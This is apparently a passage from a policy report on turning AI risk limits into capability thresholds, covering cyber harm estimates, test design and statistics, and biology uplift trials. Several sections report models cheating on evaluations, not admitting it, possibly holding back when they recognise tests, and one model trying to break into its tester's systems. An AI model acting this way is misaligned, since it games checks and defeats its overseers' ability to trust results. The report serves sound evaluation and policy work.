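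A British limit could not control the total risk, because most of the companies that build the most advanced models have their headquarters in the United States or China, outside British jurisdiction. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee has asked for evidence on how Britain could secure a global convention on AI safety during its 2027 G20 presidency.

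## Working from a risk limit to a capability threshold: the case of cyberattacks

Even if a government set a risk limit for AI, a developer could not check a new model against it directly, because tests measure what the model can do and the limit concerns the harm people will do with it. Somebody has to estimate how much harm a model with a given test score would lead to under given safeguards. This is easiest to try for cybercrime, because it happens constantly and victims can report what they lost. The best public attempt gives a fairly strong reason not to give everyone access to a capable model without effective safeguards, but it does not yield a capability threshold.

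### From a limit to a pair of indicators

*A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to turn a risk limit into rules that a developer can follow day to day. The developer chooses one indicator of a model's capability, such as a test score, and one of how well its safeguards work, such as how many times a month users get around them. It then sets a threshold for the capability indicator and a target for the safeguard indicator. Whenever a model's capability passes the threshold, its safeguards must meet the target. If both values are set correctly, a developer that follows this rule stays within the risk limit.

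In a hypothetical example from *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework*, a model that scores 60% on Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, would need level 3 on RAND's scale of security against theft. That level of security would keep the yearly chance of $500 million in damage below 1%. According to a footnote, such links between capability, security and risk are still hard to establish.

Fixing any two of the risk limit, the capability and the safeguards determines the third. Suppose the limit is $10 million of expected harm a year, and a model without safeguards would cause $200 million. The safeguards must then prevent 95% of the harm. If the best available safeguards prevent only 80%, the developer can release only models that would cause at most $50 million a year without them. Campos and colleagues expect developers to be limited by the available safeguards often, because few exist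 against the most serious risks. A developer that cannot reach the required level of protection would have to pause development.

### Six steps from a scenario to an estimate

To find the right pair of values, a developer needs a risk model, which is a calculation that links what an AI system can do to the harm that results. Murray, Barrett and colleagues (2025), in *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling*, set out six steps for building one:

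1. Choose the scenarios. Analysts combine types of attacker, target and attack, then keep a small representative set. For cyberattacks, standard lists give about 560 combinations.
2. Break each scenario into numbers: how many attackers there are, how often each one tries in a year, how likely an attempt is to succeed, and how much damage a success does.
3. Estimate those numbers for attackers who make little or no use of AI.
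4. Choose indicators of what an AI model can do, usually scores on public tests. The best models should still be failing part of the test, other researchers should accept it as a fair measure, and its tasks should resemble the scenario.
5. Ask experts how the numbers would change if attackers had a model that could do tasks up to a given difficulty. The experts answer separately, discuss their reasons and answer again.
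6. Combine the answers. A computer picks a value for each number from the ranges the experts gave, calculates the harm, and repeats this many times to produce a range of results.

The fifth step is the hardest to do well. Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, applied the method to nine scenarios and found that the best AI systems of the time increased the expected harm in seven. They surveyed human experts on only one scenario, because a single scenario takes weeks or months of part-time work. Nine of the 43 experts they approached took part. For the other scenarios, they used a language model to simulate five experts. Where they could compare the two, the simulated experts' probability estimates were close to the human ones, but their estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower.

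Human experts made mistakes too. One expert's estimate was a third of the starting value for attackers without AI, and the expert seems to have overlooked that value. There is some evidence that expert review catches errors. When the researchers falsified three of the twelve probabilities they sent to a reviewer, he objected to all three. The researchers still advise against using their exact numbers for decisions.

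Even a well-made estimate would be difficult to compare with a risk limit. Murray and colleagues had hoped to estimate total risk, but found that experts could give credible estimates only for narrow, detailed scenarios. They also expect their method to understate total risk when a few rare disasters cause most of the damage. A developer could therefore meet a limit in every scenario it modelled, yet exceed it once the risk from omitted scenarios is included.

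### The harm from a public release

In their July 2026 study of AI safety thresholds, Anterola and colleagues used the same structure to estimate the harm from releasing a model with strong hacking abilities. For each kind of attack:

expected harm = attempts a year × chance of success × harm per success

The harm due to AI is the result with AI minus the result without it, added up over all kinds of attack.

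For one kind of attack on company networks, Anterola and colleagues find the chance of success by multiplying the chances at seven stages where an attacker might fail:

0.60 × 0.50 × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.90 × 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.084

Only about 8% of attempts get through all seven. When an attacker has several routes and needs only one to work, analysts instead multiply the chances of failure and subtract the result from 1. Two routes that each work half the time give a 75% chance that at least one works.

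The starting point is the harm that cybercrime already does. *Global Cybercrime Damages* (Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti, 2026) estimates it at about $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. According to GovAI's *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, individuals lose about $200 billion of this, businesses lose or spend another $200 billion when attacked, and extra spending on defence accounts for the remaining $100 billion. Losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to only $16.6 billion, but many victims never report a crime, and the FBI's figure does not cover the whole world.

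Anterola and colleagues divided the $500 billion among ten kinds of crime. They then estimated what would change if anyone could use a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. For the theft of account details, they assume 80 million attempts a year, of which 10% succeed at a cost of $10,000 each. This gives $80 billion a year without AI. They assume that AI would lead to 20% more attempts and that 12% of the extra ones would succeed:

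80 million × 0.20 × 0.12 × $10,000 = $19.2 billion

For skilled attacks on company networks, they took the chance of success from a test in which Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack in 6 of 10 trials. The ten kinds of crime fall into three groups:

| Kind of crime | Yearly harm without AI | Harm added by AI under public access |
|---|---|---|
| Low-skill crime, such as account theft and email fraud | $260 billion | $49.65 billion |
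| Skilled attacks on company networks | $150 billion | $18 billion |
| The most sophisticated attacks, including those on critical infrastructure | $90 billion | $0.25 billion |
| Total | $500 billion | $67.9 billion |

The total depends on how the model is released. Anterola and colleagues multiply the public-access figure by 2 if people can download the model's weights, because users can then copy the model and remove its protections. For public access with safety filters, the multiplier is between 0.45 and 0.60. For vetted customers, it ranges from 0.001 for the least skilled criminals, who would rarely pass the checks, to 0.09 for hostile states, which could pose as legitimate customers.

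The reference point is $1 billion in damage a year, where the dollar amount comes from California's SB 53. The estimated damage under public access is 68 times that, so safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of the public level to meet it.

### Testing the result

Every figure in the calculation is proportional to the $500 billion baseline, which could be too low by a factor of five. The first five rows of this table show Anterola and colleagues' results for the ends and centre of the confidence interval. The last two rows apply further corrections to public access.

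| Release condition | Baseline of $100 billion | Baseline of $500 billion | Baseline of $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | $27.2 billion | $135.8 billion | $271.6 billion |
| Public access | $13.6 billion | $67.9 billion | $135.8 billion |
| Public access with safety filters | $7.9 billion | $39.3 billion | $78.7 billion |
| Vetted customers | $0.06 billion | $0.32 billion | $0.63 billion |
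| Internal use only | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion | Under $0.01 billion |
| Public access, if defensive AI cancels the added low-skill crime | $3.65 billion | $18.25 billion | $36.5 billion |
| The same, with an 8.4% success rate for skilled attacks | $0.55 billion | $2.8 billion | $5.5 billion |

The first correction accounts for defensive uses of AI, whose benefit the main calculation sets to zero. A model that helps criminals write convincing emails can also help email providers filter them. Anterola and colleagues judge, without measurements, that defensive AI is most mature against low-skill crime, which makes up 73% of the added harm. If defensive AI cancelled all the added harm from low-skill crime, $18.25 billion would remain, or $3.65 billion at the low baseline.

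The 73% is uncertain. Anterola and colleagues chose the figures for the ten kinds of crime to add up to $500 billion, and they describe the large share of low-skill crime as a modelling choice. If they had assigned more of the baseline to skilled attacks, defensive AI would cancel less of the total.

The second correction concerns the chance that a skilled attack succeeds. The simulated attack gave 60%, while multiplying the probabilities of the seven stages gave 8.4%. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that both figures estimate the same quantity, but do not resolve the sevenfold gap. If the lower estimate is right, the low baseline is right, and defensive AI cancels the added low-skill crime, then a public release adds about $550 million a year, which is within the $1 billion reference. If only two of these conditions hold, the added amount still exceeds the reference.

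The number of extra attempts may be the weakest input. Anterola and colleagues themselves assumed that AI would lead to 10% to 20% more low-skill crime and 10% more skilled attacks, and their sensitivity table varies only the baseline. These increases could be far too high, but with the other main assumptions in place, the number of extra attempts would have to be about one-fourteenth of what they assumed to bring public access below $1 billion, even at the low baseline.

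Other errors probably make the harm estimate too low. The general formula compares all attacks with AI to all attacks without it, but the main calculation covers only the extra attempts. Existing criminals would presumably use the model too. If their success rate in account theft also rose from 10% to 12%, the added harm in that category would be $35.2 billion instead of $19.2 billion. Attacks that run without human help could also increase attempts by much more than 20%.

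The conclusion about public access is reasonably robust, since overturning it would take several favourable corrections at once. The conclusion about vetted customers is much weaker, because Anterola and colleagues chose the release multipliers without measurements of how often criminals pass identity checks or get around monitoring. If vetted access allowed just over three times as much harm as they assume, the harm would exceed $1 billion at the central baseline. They also assumed the order of the release conditions, from downloadable weights to internal use, when they set the multipliers.

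### One year or one incident

The $1 billion reference differs from the legal standard in SB 53, which counts damage from a single incident. The calculation adds up millions of small crimes over a year, so twenty million thefts of $50 each would reach $1 billion without any catastrophe. Anterola and colleagues acknowledge this and use the figure only as an order of magnitude.

Their inputs allow a rough answer to the legal question. The average successful attack costs more than $1 billion in only two of the ten categories, both involving attacks of national importance. They assume that AI would add 2% more attempts in these categories and that at most 1 in 500 of the extra attempts would succeed. This gives one additional billion-dollar attack about every 380 years. If the extra attempts succeeded as often as existing ones, 10% of the time, the interval would be about seven years.

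So the yearly total changes little if this guess is wrong, and it provides almost no information about the kind of disaster the law addresses. The low success rate was a guess about a model from April 2026, and it needs checking again now that OpenAI's Astra has crossed the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity.

A risk model can directly estimate the probability of a single incident. For GovAI's *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, researchers asked cybersecurity experts and experienced forecasters how likely it was that at least one worm, a malicious program that spreads by itself, would cause $10 billion or more in damage in 2026, assuming that AI had made a key ability widely available. A regulator could compare such a probability with a limit like Britain's for industrial sites.

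### Running the calculation backwards

To derive a capability threshold, a developer would start from the limit and solve for the capability that just reaches it. In the calculation by Anterola and colleagues, the only input that comes from a test of the model is the success rate in skilled attacks, *p*. With everything else fixed at the central estimates, the harm added by public access is:

$49.9 billion + $30 billion × *p*

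No success rate brings this below $1 billion, because even a model that failed every trial of the simulated attack would add $49.9 billion, almost all of it through low-skill crime. Taken literally, the limit would prohibit public access to models well below the capability level that any company treats as dangerous.

If defensive AI cancels the added low-skill crime, the calculation does produce a threshold:

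$0.25 billion + $30 billion × *p* = $1 billion, so *p* = 2.5%

A developer could then open a model to the public without further safeguards only if the model completed the simulated attack in less than 2.5% of attempts. The threshold rises to about 16% with the low baseline and falls to about 0.8% with the high one. Mythos Preview's 60% success rate exceeds all three thresholds, but a model that succeeded 5% of the time would pass or fail depending on which estimate of worldwide cybercrime is right.

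Anterola and colleagues instead propose requiring stronger safeguards once a model's rate of completing the whole simulated attack is distinguishable from zero, because no model before 2026 had completed it. They say this threshold would stand even if the harm figures were revised. It may well be a sensible warning sign, and it is much easier to check than an amount of harm, but it does not come from a risk limit. The chain that Campos and colleagues describe therefore remains incomplete even in the area with the best data.

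Part of the problem is that $1 billion is small compared with the baseline. Lukosiute and colleagues updated their report in March 2026 to describe how much AI would have to increase cybercrime to add a given amount of damage. On a baseline of $500 billion, a 2% increase adds $10 billion and a 0.2% increase adds $1 billion. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, counted economic harm as catastrophic at $20 billion a year, and one participant pointed out that cyberattacks already cause more than that.

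A question on the forum LessWrong, *is cybercrime really costing trillions per year*, raises a sharper objection. If cybercrime costs over $1 trillion a year, anything that makes criminals 1% more productive adds more than $10 billion in damage. A $10 billion limit would then seem to justify banning useful improvements to ordinary software. The objection is strong if the limit counts only the harm attackers do, but weaker if it counts net harm, because better software also helps defenders and what it saves them would be subtracted. A net limit requires an estimate of that defensive benefit, which Anterola and colleagues describe as necessary work still to be done.

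### Why a rough calculation can still help

A developer that relies on a capability threshold has made similar assumptions without writing them down. OpenAI's "High" threshold for cybersecurity covers models that remove bottlenecks to scaling up attacks. Treating a model just below that threshold as safe to release assumes that the ordinary fraud it adds would be tolerable, but the threshold includes no estimate of how much that would be. When the assumptions are written down, anyone who finds the $49.9 billion figure absurd can say which number they think is wrong, such as the 20% increase in attempts, and look for evidence. Murray and colleagues give this reason for publishing their uncertain estimates, which let experts "pinpoint exactly where they disagree".

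Insurers and security companies could check the baseline figures against their records, which nobody could do with a phrase like "meaningful uplift". Multiplying out the two most serious categories gives about seven successful attacks a year that cost at least $3 billion each, including roughly one that costs $10 billion. If the records showed far fewer such attacks, Anterola and colleagues would have to divide the $500 billion differently.

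Later data can also show that a numerical prediction is wrong. If a risk model predicts that damage will rise tenfold and yearly surveys show no change, Murray and colleagues would treat that as strong evidence against the model. A prediction that damage will rise "significantly" is much harder to refute. This check works only for large effects. No survey of cybercrime would detect a 0.2% rise, so a developer could exceed a $1 billion limit without anyone noticing. The check will also become harder with time, because as criminals adopt AI, researchers will no longer be able to tell how much damage they would have done without it, as Jackson and colleagues point out.

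Jackson and colleagues see value in building a risk model even before anyone puts numbers in it, because the work reveals which evidence is missing. In this case, the simulated attack measures a model's ability to break into company networks, but about three-quarters of the estimated harm comes from low-skill crime, which that test does not measure. A study of how much AI increases ordinary fraud, and how much of that increase defenders can stop, would narrow the estimate of yearly harm more than repeating the same test.

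## Specifying the capability test: trials, conditions and confidence

With a budget of 100 million tokens, Claude Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack on a company network in 6 of 10 attempts. With fewer than 30 million tokens, no model that the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested could complete it. Outsiders can therefore learn little from a test score unless the tester fixed the conditions in advance. Even then, ten attempts can show that a model has a dangerous ability but are far too few to show that it lacks one.

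### The network test

AISI built the simulation, called The Last Ones, which Folkerts and colleagues used in a 2026 paper. The model starts with access to the network and has to complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over entirely. AISI estimates that a human would need about 20 hours.

No model finished all 32 steps until April 2026, when Mythos Preview did so in 3 of 10 attempts, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*. The score of 6 of 10 came from a newer version of Mythos Preview, according to AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* GPT-5.5 succeeded in 2 of 10 attempts at first and 3 of 10 in later testing.

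The rise from 3 to 6 could easily be luck, since two equally capable versions would differ by at least that much about a quarter of the time. Better evidence of improvement comes from a second simulation, Cooling Tower, which the newer version completed in 3 of 10 attempts and the earlier version never completed. Because versions can differ this much, a specification has to identify the exact version under test.

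### Seven choices to settle in advance

A tester who wants a particular result can get it by adjusting any of seven things:

| Choice | How it could pass a dangerous model | How it could fail a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Task set | Use tasks that are broken or unlike the real danger | Use undefended targets, or flaws the model has memorised |
| Tools | Withhold software that an attacker would have | Supply source code or network access that an attacker would lack |
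| Computing budget | Stop each attempt before it could succeed | Allow more than any likely attacker could afford |
| Elicitation | Test a version trained to refuse, with crude supporting software | Add months of expert tuning that no attacker could match |
| Number of trials | Run too few to see a rare success | Keep going until one attempt succeeds |
| Scoring | Ignore an attempt that completes 31 of 32 steps | Count a shortcut as a success |
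| Unclear result | Treat it as a pass | Treat it as a fail, however weak the evidence |

The network test shows the difficulty with task sets. It has no active defenders and does not penalize a model for setting off alarms. AISI therefore concludes that Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks, but AISI cannot say whether the model could attack well-defended ones. Failures can be just as hard to interpret. Cooling Tower is meant to test attacks on industrial equipment, but the earlier version of Mythos Preview got stuck in the ordinary office systems, so the result showed little about its ability to attack the equipment.

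Repeating the same simulation more times would not solve this problem. It would measure how much results vary by chance on that network, but a model that succeeds 60% of the time there might always fail on another.

Tasks can also leak their answers. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a biology test in which the model had to identify the proteins that bind to a target. OpenAI retired the test partly because some versions of the model inferred from a label in the test software, which included "single_true", that each question had only one right answer. In a hacking test, Astra failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, then recalled a different published flaw and exploited that instead.

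Training a model to refuse dangerous requests can hide what it is able to do. OpenAI therefore reports results from a "helpful-only" version in areas of biology where it has trained its models to refuse. A model that recognises a test may also hold back deliberately, which is harder to correct.

### Computing budget

AISI's minimum of 30 million tokens weakens some of the published evidence that earlier models were safe. Anterola and colleagues list Claude Opus 4.5 as completing the network test in 0 of 15 attempts. But AISI reports that only 5 of those runs had the full budget of 100 million tokens, and the other 10 stopped at 10 million, a budget at which no model has succeeded. Likewise, only 5 of the 10 runs for GPT-5.3 Codex had the full budget.

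The effect of the token budget varies by subject. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, gave models far more tokens than testers usually allow. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens added about 12 percentage points to the average score. On a medical test, raising it from 16,000 to 10 million added less than half a point. Three of the five models they ran on the network test were still making progress at the 100-million-token limit.

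If a model's score is still rising when it reaches the token limit, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can do, as AISI's *More compute, more capability* points out. AISI also measured how long a hacking task can be, in human working time, for a model to complete it 80% of the time. For one recent model, this length rose from about 40 minutes with a budget of 2.5 million tokens to about 4 hours with 50 million. Newer models gain more from a larger budget than older ones, so a developer that keeps the same small budget for every model will underestimate each new one by more.

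A very large budget is not always right either. If a threshold concerns amateur criminals, the tester should allow what amateurs can afford, whereas a hostile state could spend far more. But token prices tend to fall, so criminals may later be able to afford an attack that only a state can afford this year. Reporting the score at several budgets would cover both cases, as long as the specification names the budget at which the threshold applies.

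The test specification also has to define a single attempt. McFadyen and colleagues let models submit many answers to difficult academic questions. Extra submissions raised the score by about 25 points with feedback on whether each answer was right, and by about 9 without it. A hacker can often see whether an attack has worked, but someone following a model's instructions for a laboratory procedure may not find out for weeks.

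### Scoring a model that cheats

In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure the length of software task that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol could complete half the time. METR detected cheating more often than in any public model it had tested in the same way, and the result depended almost entirely on how it scored those attempts. R&D World reported the three possibilities:

- If cheating counts as failure, METR's usual rule, the answer is about 11 hours.
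- If cheating counts as success, the answer is over 270 hours.
- If METR discards those attempts, the answer is 71 hours, with a confidence interval from 13 to 11,400.

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Fixing its usual rule in advance would have prevented anyone from choosing the most convenient figure, but the figure could still be wrong. A model that cheats on a task might have been able to do it without cheating, so counting every such attempt as a failure could let a dangerous model pass.

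AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that every model examined attempted to cheat some of the time, and that models did not reliably admit it when asked. AISI staff therefore read the transcripts before publishing a score. In one test that AISI had accidentally made impossible, a model ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The model failed the task, but if a threshold concerns hacking ability, this attempt may be more informative than the score. A specification should require testers to report such behaviour separately from the pass rate.

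### What ten attempts can show

The formula for a shutdown system that works many times in a row also applies to a model that fails many times in a row. If a model's true success rate is 5%, the chance that it fails ten independent attempts is:

0.95¹⁰ = 0.60

If a model succeeds on 5% of attempts, about six in ten tests of ten attempts each would record no success. A 5% rate is still dangerous, because an attacker who can try 14 times has about an even chance of succeeding at least once. To have a 95% chance of seeing a success, the tester needs 59 attempts, since 0.95⁵⁹ is just under 0.05. At up to 100 million tokens per attempt, 59 attempts would use up to 5.9 billion tokens, compared with 1 billion for ten.

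If a model fails all 10 attempts, its true success rate could still plausibly be as high as about 26%. (The 3/*n* rule gives 30%, but it is accurate only for longer runs.) Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3 Codex each scored 0 of 10, and Anterola and colleagues list their success rates as below 5%. The rates may well be that low, but ten attempts are too few to establish it.

The table applies this reasoning to the published results, using an illustrative limit of 5%. Each bound has 95% confidence. The last row is hypothetical.

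| Model | Full completions | Lowest plausible rate | Highest plausible rate | Shown to be above 5%? | Shown to be below 5%? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, full-budget runs only | 0 of 5 | 0% | 45% | No | No |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% | 26% | No | No |
| GPT-5.5, first result | 2 of 10 | 4% | 51% | No | No |
| GPT-5.5, later result | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% | Yes | No |
| Mythos Preview, earlier version | 3 of 10 | 9% | 61% | Yes | No |
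| Mythos Preview, newer version | 6 of 10 | 30% | 85% | Yes | No |
| A model with no success in 59 attempts | 0 of 59 | 0% | Just under 5% | No | Yes |

None of the real results shows that a model is below the limit. A stricter limit would require still more attempts. One version of the harm calculation for cyberattacks gives a limit of 2.5%, and a developer would need 119 attempts without a success to show that a model is below it.

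### A trigger that any success satisfies

Anterola and colleagues use a confidence interval to decide whether a model's completion rate on the network test is distinguishable from zero. Their trigger is met if the lower bound of the Clopper-Pearson interval for that rate is above zero, with the budget, software and number of trials fixed in advance.

A Clopper-Pearson interval contains the success rates that are reasonably compatible with a result. At the usual 95% level, its lower end is the rate at which at least this many successes would occur 2.5% of the time, and its upper end is the rate at which this many or fewer would. For 2 successes in 10 attempts, the interval runs from about 3% to 56%. This is slightly wider than the range in the table because it allows for error at both ends at once.

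For one success in *n* attempts, the lower end is the value of *p* that solves:

1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.025

With ten attempts, *p* is about 0.25%. With 1,000 attempts it is about 0.0025%, which is still above zero. A test therefore satisfies the rule if and only if it has at least one success. Anterola and colleagues added the bound so that the outcome would not depend on "a single noisy draw", but it has no effect.

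The rule that one success is enough is still defensible, because one genuine success proves that the model can complete the attack. Anterola and colleagues also argue, reasonably, that people will find it harder to dispute the difference between zero and one than a limit such as 5%. However, the rule becomes stricter as the number of attempts increases. A model with a true success rate of 0.1% would trigger it in about 1% of ten-attempt tests and 63% of 1,000-attempt tests. A developer that wanted to avoid the trigger would therefore run as few attempts as it could.

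Requiring the lower bound to exceed 5% would make the confidence level matter, but the test would miss dangerous models more often. With ten attempts, a model would need three successes to trigger the safeguards, and a model with a true success rate of 20% would fall short about two-thirds of the time.

### What to do when the result is unclear

Most short tests are inconclusive, so the default matters more than the exact limit. The default can be to require safeguards only if the test shows that a model is dangerous, or to require them unless the test shows that it is safe. With a limit of 5%, Claude Opus 4.6 would need extra safeguards only under the second default.

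The choice of default also affects how many trials a developer wants to run. A small test rarely proves anything, so a developer benefits from running fewer trials if somebody has to prove danger, and more if the developer has to prove safety. This is a strong argument for requiring proof of safety, since the developer controls the model and can pay for the trials.

The objection to the second default is that it catches models nobody fears. GPT-4o, released in 2024, completed 0 of 10 attempts with a budget of 10 million tokens. On that evidence alone, its success rate could be as high as 26%, but it averaged only 1.7 of the 32 steps, while Claude Opus 4.6 averaged 16. A sensible specification would let a developer use partial progress to clear a model that is far from finishing, and require the longer test only for models that come close.

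Testers could also let the results determine the number of trials. AISI's *Optimal stopping* introduces software that keeps testing until the estimate is precise enough or has stopped changing. On public tests, it cut the number of planned trials by 57% to 97% without affecting the scores. It saves the fewest trials when a model rarely shows a dangerous ability, because it requires more data when the estimated success rate is below 1%. The stopping rule has to be fixed beforehand, or a developer could stop as soon as it got the result it wanted.

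### Tests that have become too easy

A test is saturated when the best models score too highly for it to tell them apart. AISI's set of narrower hacking tasks is nearly saturated. Mythos Preview completed all six of the longest tasks, which would each take an expert at least eight hours, in every attempt. AISI limits models to 2.5 million tokens per task so that it can still compare them, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do. The limit is reasonable for tracking progress but would be a poor choice in a test used to clear a model for release.

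A saturated test can show that a model has reached the level the test measures, but it cannot show that the model is below a higher level. Tests can saturate quickly. Campos and colleagues paired a hypothetical threshold of 60% on Cybench with a level of security, but the best models now score about 93%, and Anterola and colleagues exclude the test as saturated. OpenAI has retired both of the automated tests it used to assess "High" cyber ability for the same reason.

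A specification should therefore state the score at which a test will be retired and how to classify models until a harder test is ready. The developer should set the new pass mark before it sees the new model's score. OpenAI's replacement biology tests have preliminary thresholds based partly on a survey of 14 outside experts, and the company admits that setting them was difficult. Astra did not cross any of these thresholds, so an outsider would want to know when OpenAI set them.

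### GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview

In April 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic had models with similar results on the network test but very different rules for them. OpenAI had first treated a model as High for cybersecurity in February, before any model had completed the test, and it strengthened its cyber safeguards with each later launch, including that of GPT-5.5 (*GPT-5.5 System Card*, published 23 April 2026). Anthropic had no cyber threshold. An earlier version of its policy had postponed defining one, and the February 2026 version dropped the category, although the company still tested for hacking ability.

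Anthropic nevertheless released its model more cautiously. It announced Mythos Preview on 7 April without making it generally available, while GPT-5.5 was open to the public by the end of the month (Willison, 2026). The restricted release was meant to give cyber defenders a head start. Axios' *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers* (2026) reported in May that this lead was disappearing faster than expected, since GPT-5.5 had completed the network test in 2 of 10 attempts and Mythos Preview in 3.

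Ten attempts per model are too few to show which of the two was better at the test. An outsider also could not have predicted from the companies' policies which model would be harder to get access to. Anthropic limited access to Mythos Preview voluntarily, and opening it to everyone would not have triggered anything in the company's policy.

### Astra

OpenAI's handling of Astra is a clear example of a company acting before it had proof. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* noted that the assessment was preliminary and that OpenAI had not yet classified the model as Critical. The company still isolated its testing environments, strengthened the encryption of the model's weights, monitored all of Astra's work as an agent, and paused any activity that did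 not meet the new rules.

By 1 September, OpenAI had enough evidence to declare that Astra met the threshold. In the most demanding tests, its experts gave Astra a goal, source code and standard tools, but were not allowed to offer any ideas. Astra broke into a browser in 29 hours, but the experts found that the copy it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public version. They asked Astra to adapt the attack to the public version, which took another 12 hours. Astra also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

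An outside test by Irregular, a security company, was less conclusive. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges involving real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, but it solved none of the seven hardest, and Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. The last result matters because OpenAI had kept the GPT-5.6 models below Critical partly on the grounds that they could not attack hardened targets from start to finish without help.

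Different test conditions may explain the disagreement. OpenAI gave Astra web access and let it use up to 64 assisting agents, while Irregular tested it without access to the public internet. The two may also have meant different things by "hardened". Since the threshold concerns what a model *can* do, OpenAI was right to give more weight to the successes in its own test than to the failures in Irregular's. But a company that wanted to avoid the Critical label could have chosen Irregular's test and defended the choice.

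OpenAI imposed most of the internal restrictions in August, when it only suspected that Astra was Critical. On 28 August, four days before declaring Astra Critical, it restarted a large training run that it had paused. The designation mainly affected the terms of release. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the public launch on 3 September, with monitoring for unauthorised actions by the model. OpenAI initially let only a small group of testers use Astra for advanced cybersecurity work, and made the model refuse more types of requests from accounts it considered high-risk.

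## Testing thresholds that need a comparison: help with biological weapons and faster AI research

OpenAI could establish that Astra had crossed a cybersecurity threshold by watching it break into a browser. A threshold for biological weapons usually concerns how much a model helps a person, so a tester also has to know how that person would have done without it. Researchers call the difference uplift and can measure it in a randomized trial, but the trials so far have been too small to settle whether a model has crossed a threshold. Thresholds for AI research compare the speed of progress with its speed before AI contributed much. Testers have to take that baseline from the company's own past, because no company can run a copy of itself without AI.

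### What the biological thresholds compare

Anterola and colleagues collected the wording of the three leading companies' thresholds from frameworks published up to April 2026.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | Compared with | How much help |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, lower | People with basic technical backgrounds | Not stated | "Significantly" helps them make or obtain and then use a weapon |
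| Anthropic, upper | Threat actors such as moderately resourced teams with expert backing | Not stated | "Significantly" helps them cause damage far beyond that of COVID-19 |
| OpenAI, High | Novices | Unlimited access to the tools of 2021 | "Meaningful" help that enables them to create a known threat |
| OpenAI, Critical | Experts, or nobody if the model works alone | Not stated | Enables a highly dangerous new threat, or completes the whole process |
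| Google DeepMind | People with low to medium resources | A world without generative AI | Enough to add expected harm "at severe scale" |

The lower thresholds describe broadly similar people, and Anterola and colleagues think the companies could in principle agree on a common threshold. The baselines differ more. Suppose a novice has a 2% chance of success with the tools of 2021, 4% with the models already on the market and 5% with a new model. The new model adds three percentage points compared with the tools of 2021, which are OpenAI's baseline, but only one compared with the models already on the market. Anthropic's wording allows either comparison.

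OpenAI's fixed baseline becomes harder to reproduce each year because testers can keep a control group from using chatbots but can't limit it to the internet as it was in 2021.

Anthropic has admitted that its wording is hard to apply. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.7, its report on the model's abilities and risks, it wrote of the lower threshold that "it is hard to be confident regarding whether a model passes". It also wrote that, if the upper threshold is taken literally, "many models already" give significant help to people working on new weapons. Anthropic considered that reading too literal because it did not match the risks the policy was meant to address, and expected to revise the wording. Anthropic may well be right about the risk, but once a company sets aside the literal meaning of its threshold, outsiders can no longer use the text to check the company's decision.

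### A trial with 153 novices

In a randomized trial of uplift, researchers recruit people without laboratory experience and randomly assign them to two groups. Both groups get the same tasks, equipment and time, but only one may use AI models. If the difference in results is larger than chance would plausibly produce, the models are the likely cause.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest public trial of this kind, which ran for eight weeks between June and August 2025. The researchers recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, who worked alone in a laboratory on five harmless tasks that stood in for producing a dangerous virus. There were 39 sessions of four hours each. The 77 people in the AI group could use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without safety classifiers.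 The other 76 could use search engines, videos and forums, but the researchers blocked AI models on their computers. The graders did not know which group the work came from.

The preregistered main measure was the share of people who completed all three core tasks. Four people in the AI group did so (5.2%), compared with five in the other group (6.6%).

Other results suggest that the models gave some help. On one of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the others. The AI group also did better at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added later, Hong and colleagues combined the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical one about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62.

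The trial therefore doesn't show that the models were harmless. On the main measure, the 95% confidence interval runs from about a quarter of the control group's success rate to 2.6 times that rate. That range includes a doubling, which many people would call significant help.

### How many people a trial needs

Suppose a regulator wants to know whether a model raises novices' success rate from 5% to 10%. Researchers usually want 80% power, meaning that the trial would detect a real rise of this size four times out of five. They also usually accept a 5% chance of a false alarm. Each group then needs about:

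7.85 × (0.05 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.90) ÷ (0.10 − 0.05)² = 432 people

The two products in brackets measure how much chance affects each group's result. The 7.85 is (1.96 + 0.84)², where 1.96 comes from the 5% chance of a false alarm and 0.84 from the 80% power. The trial needs about 860 people in total, more than five times as many as Hong and colleagues recruited. At 156 hours each, they would spend about 134,000 hours in the laboratory.

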